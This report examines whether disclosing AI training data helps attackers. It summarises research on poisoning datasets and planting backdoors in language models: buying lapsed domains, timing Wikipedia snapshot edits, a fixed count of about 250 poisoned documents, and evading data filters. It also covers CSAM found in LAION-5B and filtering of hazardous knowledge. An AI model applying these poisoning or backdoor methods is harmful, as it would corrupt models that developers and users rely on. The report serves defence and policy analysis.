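Researchers long studied the effects of altering a training set without asking how an attacker would do it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) took up that question for large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which consist of web addresses and captions. Owners of the linked domains sometimes let their registrations lapse, so an attacker could buy a domain and replace its pictures.

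Researchers calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M for $60. To test whether such a small share matters, they simulated an attack on their own computers. Swapping 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought lapsed domains that image datasets still linked to, served no pictures from them, and recorded the visits. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

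Wikipedia had a related weakness. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia releases on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit could remain in a copy after editors removed it from the live site. The team estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a copy, although rate limits and bans would probably have kept the real figure well below that. The team warned Wikipedia and the dataset maintainers. It also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had exploited lapsed domains and found none.

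Studies of language models used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For Olmo 3's pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens, that would mean planting 6 billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

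Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest processed 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean data would weaken the attack. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

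In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor reliably, while 100 were too few. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced nonsense. The largest model was as vulnerable as the smaller ones, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned existing models. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

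The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table shows what share of a corpus that is.

| Corpus | Tokens | Share that is poisoned | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the study | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| Largest model in the study | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix, if 250 documents were still enough | 6 trillion | 0.000007% | 14 million |

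The last row is an extrapolation. The Olmo 3 mix is about 23 times larger than the biggest corpus in the study, which did not establish whether the pattern holds at that size. If it does, inspection by sampling looks very unlikely to work. A random 1% sample of the mix's 3.15 billion web documents would have a 92% chance of containing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, but a reviewer would have to recognise it among 31.5 million others.

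The study also has limits that make the threat look smaller. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and of little use to most attackers. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When it kept training models with a different backdoor on clean text, the effect slowly weakened. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviour partly survived later tuning in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but the poison made up 0.1% of the data. The near-constant number may not hold generally, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives a relationship that depends on training conditions.

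Developers cannot rely on screening the data instead. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in fine-tuning data, and it survived eleven data-cleaning methods, including some that used full knowledge of the attack. The attack's success depended on the percentage of altered examples, whereas in the experiments of Souly and colleagues it depended on their number.

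### What a disclosure would add

Attackers already know that developers train on Wikipedia, public code and large web archives. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl in their public summaries, and the Olmo team has published its whole training mix. Attackers don't need to control a website, because they can add text to other people's pages, for example in public comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated a 0.15% probability across Common Crawl that such text reaches a pretraining corpus. That could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's data, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of it.

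In its own account of the 2025 study, Anthropic argues that attackers already found it harder to get a text into the corpus than to write enough documents. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because an attacker must choose the planted text before the developer inspects the data. This is a good reason to publish research on poisoning but a weaker reason to publish a corpus, since the developer can inspect its own data in private.

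A disclosure is dangerous if it shows an attacker what a developer will collect, when the developer will collect it, or how to get text past the developer's filters.

Publishing the addresses of individual items helps an attacker most if other people will use them to download the data again. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with no inside knowledge, only the published list. The list shows exactly which pages to alter, and the attack can work years after the list's release. It endangers people who download the data later, but not a developer that kept its original copies.

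**Exact filter rules** probably come next. Only about one in eighty of the web documents the Olmo team started with reached the final mix. If the filters treated poisoned pages like any others, about three of every 250 would get through, and an attacker who knew the rules could try to get more through. Zingg and colleagues consider this especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases a model's weights. They cite three studies in which attackers who knew a filter could evade it. Two of them, from 2022 and 2023, concern detectors built to find backdoors, which differ from the quality filters that remove most web pages.

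How much an attacker would gain from knowing a quality filter's rules depends on the text they plant. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that such filters removed 97% of its maze pages, so knowing the rules could help somebody who plants obvious nonsense. But the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the deliberately faulty code in the paper's tests, and published poisoning attacks passed at rates close to those of clean text. These filters judge how a text looks and do not check whether it is correct, so an attacker who writes fluently may not need to know the rules. The case for secrecy is stronger for a filter designed to catch poison.

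The general descriptions that EU and California law require are much less useful to an attacker, who learns nothing new from a sentence such as "we remove spam and duplicates."

Membership queries, the disclosure that copyright holders most need, would also be of some use to attackers. Someone who had planted texts could learn which ones were in the corpus. A complete public corpus gives the same information, as the discovery of the maze page in FineWeb shows. This information would come too late to change that corpus, but it could guide an attack on the next one. A developer could make queries harder to misuse by limiting their number or by requiring people to show a connection to the work.

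**The EU domain list** would add less to what an attacker knows. It names the largest sites in a crawl, many of which an attacker could guess, and anyone can already look up which pages Common Crawl has captured. The list would be more informative about a smaller forum that the developer's own crawler visits but Common Crawl does not. Some listed domains will also lapse, and an attacker could buy them. On the day COYO-700M, an image dataset similar to LAION-400M, came out, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that could have been bought for less than $1,000 in total. But the EU list describes a finished crawl, so an attack would work only if the developer returned to the site, collected the new text and kept it after filtering.

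**Collection dates** give attackers almost no help if they are in the past. An attacker who knows when OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended learns only that it missed pages posted later. The weakness in Wikipedia's copies depended on the precise schedule that Wikipedia published for future copies. A developer would create a similar risk by announcing the hour of its next visit to a site, but no law requires this.

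| Disclosure | What it adds for an attacker | Evidence | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of individual items that others will download | Much: shows exactly what to alter | Carlini and colleagues measured it for image datasets | No |
| Exact filter code and thresholds | Some: helps a text pass | Studies of evasion, mostly of other kinds of filter | No |
| Membership queries or the full corpus | Some: shows which attempts worked | Not measured | No |
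| Domain list | Little: confirms less obvious sites | Not measured | EU |
| Past collection dates | Very little | Not measured; the Wikipedia estimate concerns future dates | EU and California |
| General description of filters | Almost nothing | Not measured | EU and California |

Only the first row rests on a direct measurement of what an attacker could do with the disclosure. The order of the other rows is a judgement, and the second and third could be swapped. To measure the effect of a domain list, researchers would have to compare how much harmless test text people can get into a corpus with and without the list. Zingg and colleagues leave the size of the added risk to future research.

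The legally required disclosures are also of little use to defenders. Nobody could have found the ZebraLogic puzzles or the maze page from a public summary, because finding them required the data itself. Carlini and colleagues recommended more openness even for the datasets they had shown to be vulnerable. The maintainers of six of these datasets followed their advice and published a hash of each picture next to its address, so that people who download the data can detect whether a picture has been swapped.

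## Whether disclosure leads people to hazardous material

Besides poisoning, some developers and safety researchers worry about what people could find in a training corpus if its contents or sources were public. How disclosure could cause harm depends on the material. A published link can lead straight to an illegal image. A technical document that would help someone make a weapon may be legal and already public, so a disclosure is dangerous mainly if it shows which documents are useful. Disclosing personal or confidential information exposes a person or organisation that may not know a developer has it.

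### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data for AI research, released LAION-5B in 2022, a dataset listing the web addresses and captions of more than 5.8 billion pictures found by Common Crawl. LAION did not host the pictures, so anyone training on them had to download them from the original sites. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the dataset, and Google used LAION data for the first version of its Imagen generator, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

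In 2023, a researcher who had looked at captions in a public dataset suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material. The researcher told David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services. Thiel began work on the tip that September, according to Fortune (2023).

Possessing child abuse images is illegal in most countries, so Thiel needed to find them without looking at them. Child protection organisations keep hashes of the abuse images they have already identified. An ordinary hash matches only an identical file, so Thiel also used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose fingerprints stay similar when a picture is resized or slightly edited. For images that nobody had catalogued, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes searching for pictures close to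 a known match and using classifiers. The team did not view any abuse content. It reported the images' web addresses to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed matches where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media reported that the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The confirmed images amount to about one link in every 5.8 million. Even so, Thiel told 404 Media, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures certainly held illegal material unless they had taken "extraordinary measures to stop it".

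LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, and described the withdrawal as temporary (LAION, 2023). It could not recall the copies that other people already had, and the Stanford team noted that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the pictures. LAION complained that it had heard about the problem from a journalist, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. It argued that Stanford should have warned it first, so that it could remove the links before anyone exploited them.

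In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes of the pictures in its own dataset, which it had computed in March 2023 after Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could swap the pictures behind published links. It found 2,236 matching links and removed them without opening any. LAION (2024) estimates that more than half of them no longer worked.

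Organisations with copies of the old version also needed to know which links to delete. Publishing a list of the 2,236 links would have shown them, but it would also have created a directory of child abuse images. LAION avoided this by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time. Anyone can compare the two versions and delete all the removed links without learning which ones matched known abuse images, as fewer than one in 10,000 did. People who want the new version must also state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

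Critics of openness can point out that for more than a year, anyone could download a file containing about a thousand working links to child abuse images. The captions were enough to make one reader suspicious, so they could have helped someone with worse motives find the images. People who downloaded the pictures in good faith ended up with illegal files, and developers trained image generators on pictures of real abuse. Thiel, quoted by PetaPixel, said that a scrape of the whole web should have stayed within a research project, if it existed at all, and needed "a lot more rigorous attention" before open release.

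But Thiel could test the tip only because the dataset was public. Stanford could then report the links so that the images could be removed from the web, where many had stayed online although child protection organisations already knew of them. Stanford did not scan any other dataset. A company that had privately scraped the same websites could have held the same images, and no outsider could have checked. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treated the finding as an extreme example of developers failing to keep or share clear records.

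The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. LAION filtered the data before releasing it but later concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough. It now recommends that dataset builders also check against hash lists from expert organisations. Many of the pictures were already on such lists, so a check before release would probably have removed most of them without making the dataset less open.

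Neither Stanford's summary nor LAION's account mentions anyone using LAION-5B to find abuse images. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because such a person would hide it and LAION could not see who followed the links, which led to other people's servers. The documented harm is that developers and researchers collected the images unintentionally.

### Lists of dangerous documents

Most documents that could help someone make a biological weapon are scientific papers that anyone may read, so naming one in a list of training data seems to reveal nothing. The risk comes from lists that single out such papers. Developers now have a reason to make these lists, because removing dangerous knowledge from training data can work as a safeguard.

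O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Its stand-in for dangerous knowledge was biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A first filter flagged the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest filtering method removed all of them. In more selective versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some. Even the most thorough filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

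The strictly filtered model knew much less about the stand-in topics. On the harder of two tests, it scored 24%, about the same as guessing, against 36% for the unfiltered model. On a multiple-choice test, it scored 35%, still above chance, against 43%. Its average general-knowledge score was only half a percentage point lower. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this training for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the team had added after training.

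The experiment used small models and test questions about a stand-in for hazardous material, so it does not show how well filtering would work in a leading commercial system. A filtered model could still answer a question if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Combining such passages with further training defeated every defence the team tried.

Both methods require good documents, and a list of what the developer removed would identify them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding such documents may be the main obstacle for an attacker, because anyone able to do a little further training can easily afford to do more. The stand-in benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and its makers share the documents only with people who register.

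A list would also save a reader time searching. Suppose that one document in 2,000 in a corpus would really help someone plan an attack, and that the filters catch all of these. A person reading the corpus at random would read 2,000 documents, on average, for each useful one. If the developer published everything rejected by the strictest filter in the study, which removed about 8.4% of the pretraining documents, that number would fall to about 168. With the rejects of the most selective filter, which removed only 0.94%, it would fall to about 19. A more precise filter therefore produces a more dangerous list, and LAION used the same principle when it hid 2,236 links among millions of others.

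The list would also transfer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on documents that experts had labelled, so a beginner could learn from its rejects which papers specialists worry about. Similarly, if a developer published the share of each website's pages that its weapons filter had rejected, readers could see where dangerous knowledge is most concentrated, even though every page was public.

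O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". Somebody with enough computing power could repeat much of the search, so withholding them mostly affects people with fewer resources. A list of the documents would also help these people most, since a trained biologist can find the papers without one. Nobody has measured how much a list would help either group.

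The argument is weaker for hacking. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the corpus and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. It did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

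The removal thus cancelled only about a sixth of the new model's gain over the old one. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came with broad coding data. An attacker with a list of what Moonshot removed could at best recover the few points the model lost through the removal. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Hacking skill seems to depend much more on general programming, which no developer of a coding model will remove from the training data.

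### Controlled access to biological data

Developers of some models that train on genetic or protein sequences instead of text have also tried leaving out dangerous data. The protein model ESM3 became noticeably worse at virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of DNA, predicts poorly for human viruses because its developers excluded the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, reports that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts. Other researchers restored part of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on some of the excluded data.

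One developer's restraint achieves little while the data is freely available. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that legitimate researchers should have such data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". She also says developers have no expert guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess about what to exclude.

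*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. The team published a related proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, in *Science*. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

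| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who downloads what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
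| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Advance screening of users, inside a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. For AI training, Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar the export of models trained on the most hazardous data, since a model can reveal what it learned. Under their proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would also apply to privately funded scientists. Past American rules often covered only people with government grants. Researchers could appeal decisions and would get them by a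 guaranteed deadline, whereas committees under the past rules sometimes took months.

The levels assume that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability in order to acquire it, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental results that the higher levels protect. If that became common, the levels would need revising. The framework covers only new data, because nobody can recall what is already public. It would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, and would have to do so very quickly, since scientists need to share data most urgently when a virus is spreading.

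Other 2026 proposals apply similar ideas at different stages. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends removing its most sensitive category from pretraining data and letting verified scientists ask about a less sensitive one. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a report from the security organisation NTI instead proposes tiering access to biological AI tools.

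These controls would make disclosure safer. If a developer named a dataset held in a secure environment, a curious reader would have to apply for access instead of being able to download the data.

### Personal and confidential data

While LAION was cleaning its dataset, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might contain private information about children. The pictures were not illegal. LAION could confirm only some of the reports but removed all the matching links.

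A full release makes such information much easier to find. Common Crawl can collect confidential files put online by mistake, and in a searchable corpus people can find them alongside everything else that mentions the same person. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone can search an open corpus for personal or copyrighted data, which exposes its developer to lawsuits that a closed developer may avoid. Legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data, and some developers now publish only most of their data.

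Membership queries could also leak private facts. If a developer accepted any text as a query, someone could submit a sentence containing a colleague's name and a medical condition. A yes would show that the sentence was in the corpus and, if the developer trained on users' chats, might show that the colleague had typed it. Limiting queries to published works would prevent most of this and still let an author check for a book such as *The Ferry Clerk*.

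Secrecy also harms the same people. Human Rights Watch could report the children's pictures because LAION's links were public. A person whose address is in a closed corpus usually has no way to find out, so they may never ask the developer to delete it.

### What the required disclosures would reveal

The dangerous disclosures in these cases are links, documents and lists of what a filter rejected. EU and California law require none of these. They require developers to name large datasets and, in the EU, the websites that supplied the most content.

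A domain list would have been almost useless to somebody looking for the illegal images in LAION-5B. The images came from many sources, including mainstream websites, so the list would have included well-known sites without showing which of their millions of links led to illegal images. A small site that hosted a lot of illegal material could appear only if the developer's filters had failed badly and the site ranked among the largest sources.

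Dataset names carry somewhat more risk. Until December 2023, a developer that named and linked to LAION-5B would have sent readers to a file that contained the illegal links. But the dataset was already famous, and after Stanford's discovery, disclosing its name helped people identify which image generators were affected.

A general-purpose model's training data summary would mostly list sources of weapons knowledge that any student knows, such as encyclopedias and journal publishers. A model trained on a few specialised virus collections is a harder case, because its list would be short and every entry relevant. The EU disclosure duty applies only to general-purpose models, so it probably excludes most specialised ones. Scientists also tend to describe their data in the papers that introduce these specialised models.

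Publishing exact filter rules would be more hazardous than publishing any of these names. The EU template accepts "keyword lists" as a description of a filter, but the keywords themselves would give people terms to search for. LAION filtered captions with keywords recommended by child protection organisations, and its announcement mentions the keywords without listing any.

Bloomfield and colleagues, like Stanford and LAION, do not cite a case in which someone used a published description of training data to reach hazardous material. Bloomfield and colleagues base their argument on experiments with models and on the severity of a possible pandemic. That may be enough to justify caution about a dataset of human virus experiments without waiting for a case, but it is a poor reason to withhold the name of a news website.

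### Checking a developer's filters

CAIDP points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed dangerous data if the developer discloses nothing. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they measured success. Moonshot did better by publishing results with and without the removed material. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. He notes, however, that Moonshot measured hacking ability on an internal benchmark, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the model trails closed models.

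Developers could disclose a lot without guiding people to hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues published the share of documents that each filter removed, how much computation the filtering took, and the test scores before and after filtering. They withheld only the documents. LAION published how many hashes it checked against, who supplied them, the date of the lists and how many matches it found. A commercial developer could report the same figures for abuse images and weapons knowledge. These figures would contain no addresses or search terms, and would be much more informative than a statement that the developer uses classifiers.

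These figures would not show what a filter had missed. Only somebody with access to the data can find that out, so *BioTIER* would exempt researchers who test the filtering from its ban on the most sensitive material. In 2021, LAION publicly described its measures against child abuse images, but that description could not have shown that more than a thousand links would get past such measures in LAION-5B. Thiel found them by checking the links.

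## Confidential inspection, tiered access and escrow

Thiel could check LAION-5B because anyone could download it. Outsiders cannot check a closed corpus unless the developer grants access or a law requires it. One way to allow checks without publishing the data is to give detailed information only to the people who need it, under a legal duty not to pass it on.

EU law already tiers access to some extent. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes three audiences under Article 53. The AI Office can ask for a model's technical documentation, companies that build products on the model get the information they need to comply with the law themselves, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Rightsholders count as members of the public here, so they get only the summary.

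Suppose the small press behind *The Ferry Clerk* has sold its list to a publisher with 40,000 titles, and the publisher wants to know whether a developer trained on any of them. The publisher currently has four ways to try to find out, and escrow would add a fifth.

| Route | What the publisher could learn | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether the developer names the publisher's website, or a dataset known to contain its books | The developer |
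| Request to the developer | Which of its websites the developer scraped, and perhaps which titles it used | Mostly the developer |
| Complaint to the AI Office | Perhaps that the summary was incomplete, but nothing about titles | Taxpayers, and the developer for its replies |
| Lawsuit | Which titles the developer used, from which copies, and when | Both sides, with no guarantee of getting the money back |
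| Escrow | A yes or no for each title, and more if the terms allow | Whoever the contract or law names |

### Asking the developer

The public summary is free to read but probably won't help the publisher much. The publisher has about a fifth as many titles as Books3, and even Books3 could fall below the threshold for naming a public dataset.

The publisher could then use the voluntary procedure in the European Commission's notice to send its web addresses and ask whether the developer had scraped any that are missing from the domain list. But few publishers put complete books on their own websites, and the notice sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for ignoring the request.

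A request about titles would be more useful but would take more work. Cleaning can remove a book's title page and identifying number, so the developer would have to search for the text itself. The publisher could send ten 50-word passages from different parts of each book. That would be 20 million words across the catalogue, or about 0.4% of its text if every title is as long as *The Ferry Clerk*. A single matching passage might have come from a review, but nine from the same book would almost certainly mean that the corpus contained most of it.

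The search would need little computing time. Even if each passage took the 4.5 seconds that *OLMoTrace* takes to trace a whole answer, one system checking the passages one at a time would finish in about three weeks. The publisher might worry more about sending excerpts to a company it suspects of copying its books, and would want the company to promise in writing to delete them afterwards.

At least one developer lets people check whether their work is in its training data. BigCode, a research project led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, trained its StarCoder models on The Stack, a public collection of computer code that it built. Its tool "Am I in The Stack?" lets programmers enter their GitHub username, see which of their projects are in the collection, and ask BigCode to leave them out of later versions. Code is an easy case because each project is stored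 under its owner's username. The Stack is also public, so programmers can verify the answer.

No leading commercial developer appears to have published a comparable procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to naming a contact point for rightsholders and handling copyright complaints diligently, but not to disclosing whether a work is in their training data.

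A developer has good reason not to volunteer whether it trained on a publisher's work, because an admission could become evidence in a lawsuit and the publisher could not check a denial. If the two sides disagree, the notice encourages them to try mediation, but a mediator who cannot see the data has no more evidence than the publisher does.

### What the AI Office can demand

The publisher can also complain to the AI Office through its online complaint tool. The office can act on a complaint that the developer's summary has no proper domain list, but not on a complaint that the developer used 40,000 books without permission, because it does not check individual works.

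The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes the office's main tool for getting information. The office can start with an informal dialogue, then send a formal request, which must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they write. The request can cover the documentation that the AI Act makes developers keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. This is probably broad enough to cover the full list of scraped domains, since the office could not otherwise tell whether a developer had named the right 10%. Whether it covers the corpus itself is less clear.

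Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents were insufficient, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or by other technical means, "including source code". The article does not mention training data. By contrast, the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists data sets among the things national authorities can inspect when investigating AI systems, the products built on models.

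A regulation on how these evaluations work came into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers the technical means of access, the selection of experts, and the protection of confidential information. The law firm CMS noted that the draft could require access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Even that would not replace access to the training data, because experts who query a model see its output, which can be poor evidence of what it trained on, as the dolphin article in Like Company's case against Google showed.

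Article 78 governs how authorities handle the information they receive. The text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, protects trade secrets, source code and "public and national security interests". The rules for the public summary have no such protection for security interests. A developer that fears a detailed list of sources would help somebody poison its data has a reason not to publish the list, but it could give the list to the AI Office and rely on Article 78 to keep it confidential.

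Lawyers disagree about whether Article 78 also helps developers refuse disclosure. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that it does in practice, because authorities may seek only what is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, and because a company can often block access just by claiming confidentiality. Margoni and King read the article as a limit on what authorities may pass on, which does not affect the developer's duty to disclose.

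The EU's Court of Justice has taken a similar position to Margoni and King in other fields. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that scored people's creditworthiness cited trade secrets when a person asked how it had used their data. The court held that the company must at least show the information to an authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In *Antea Polska*, a case about public contracts, it held that authorities may not simply accept a bidder's claim to secrecy. They must ask for reasons, and even when the secret is genuine, they must disclose its essential content in neutral form as far as possible. If the court treats the AI Act in the same way, a developer will not be able to refuse the AI Office merely by claiming secrecy, but it could still delay the office for a long time by arguing the point.

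Article 78 also requires authorities to secure the data they obtain and delete it when they no longer need it (myctrl.tools, *Article 78.2*). This protects developers from leaks, but if the publisher sued three years later, it could not count on the AI Office to have kept a copy.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler considers their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had either not published a training data summary or not answered earlier informal questions. The Commission separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about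 cybersecurity, including how they would prevent model theft.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name any of the companies. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, then a fine if it ignores that too. The publisher would not see the replies and would benefit only if they led a developer to publish a better summary, which would still not list the publisher's titles.

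The office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe the same team. Either figure works out to about one person per company that received copyright questions, and the same people must also handle cyberattacks and other severe risks. AI Founders (2026), in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, and expects enforcement to depend mostly on complaints until then.

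More staff would help the AI Office check domain lists but would not help the publisher find its 40,000 books. A few officials could supervise that search if a developer ran it, but the Act does not give them that task.

The AI Office could also learn about a false summary from someone inside the company. McNeil notes that the office may interview developers' staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who had downloaded a pirate library could report that the summary omitted it, which querying the model would not reliably show.

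### Searching the data in a lawsuit

A court can order a search of a training corpus for particular works, which the AI Office will not do. The best-known example is the case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* describes the central conflict, in which the newspaper wanted the training data as evidence and OpenAI argued that the data was one of its most valuable trade secrets. American courts usually resolve such conflicts with a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts see the material but forbids them to share it or use it outside the case.

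In a separate California case, a group of authors and OpenAI agreed on inspection rules in September 2024. OpenAI put the data on a secured computer, without an internet connection, at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to identify themselves, sign a log and leave their phones and cameras outside, and they could not copy the training data into their notes. These rules protect the developer well, but they slow the search because the experts cannot bring their usual tools or run a job overnight on their own machines.

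The Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI set up for them. Their lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or the original file names, and without these the newspapers could not use the results to show where their articles had been used to build the models. They had to repeat about a week of work.

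The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested, and said the affected drive was only meant for temporary storage. The training data was undamaged. But the newspapers depended on OpenAI, the company they were suing, for computers, storage and technical support, and they argued that OpenAI was better placed than they were to search its own data.

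Inspectors also cannot search data that has been deleted. OpenAI disclosed in the authors' litigation that in 2022 it had deleted Books1 and Books2, the two unexplained sources in GPT-3's training table. The authors' lawyers can still ask what the datasets contained and why OpenAI deleted them.

A lawsuit could reveal more to the publisher than any other route, including which pirate library supplied a book and on what date, but it is also by far the most expensive. Each side in an American case usually pays its own lawyers, although the court can make the loser of a copyright case pay the winner's fees. A publisher with 40,000 titles might consider the potential damages worth the expense, but a novelist with one book could realistically sue only as part of a group. The protective order may also stop the lawyers from sharing the experts' findings with the publisher's own staff, let alone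 with another publisher whose books were in the same folder.

European courts can similarly restrict a trade secret to a "confidentiality club", a small group of named people who may see it under strict conditions. Under EU law, an infringer may also have to reveal where its copies came from. A court can order an opponent to hand over evidence, but the claimant must first present the evidence it can reasonably get. The publisher would therefore need some sign that the developer used its books before a judge would let it look for proof. Like Company had no evidence of use that convinced Szpunar. The French bill is meant to solve this problem by creating a presumption of use.

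### Vetted researchers as a working model

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can see internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as the spread of disinformation. This access doesn't depend on a dispute.

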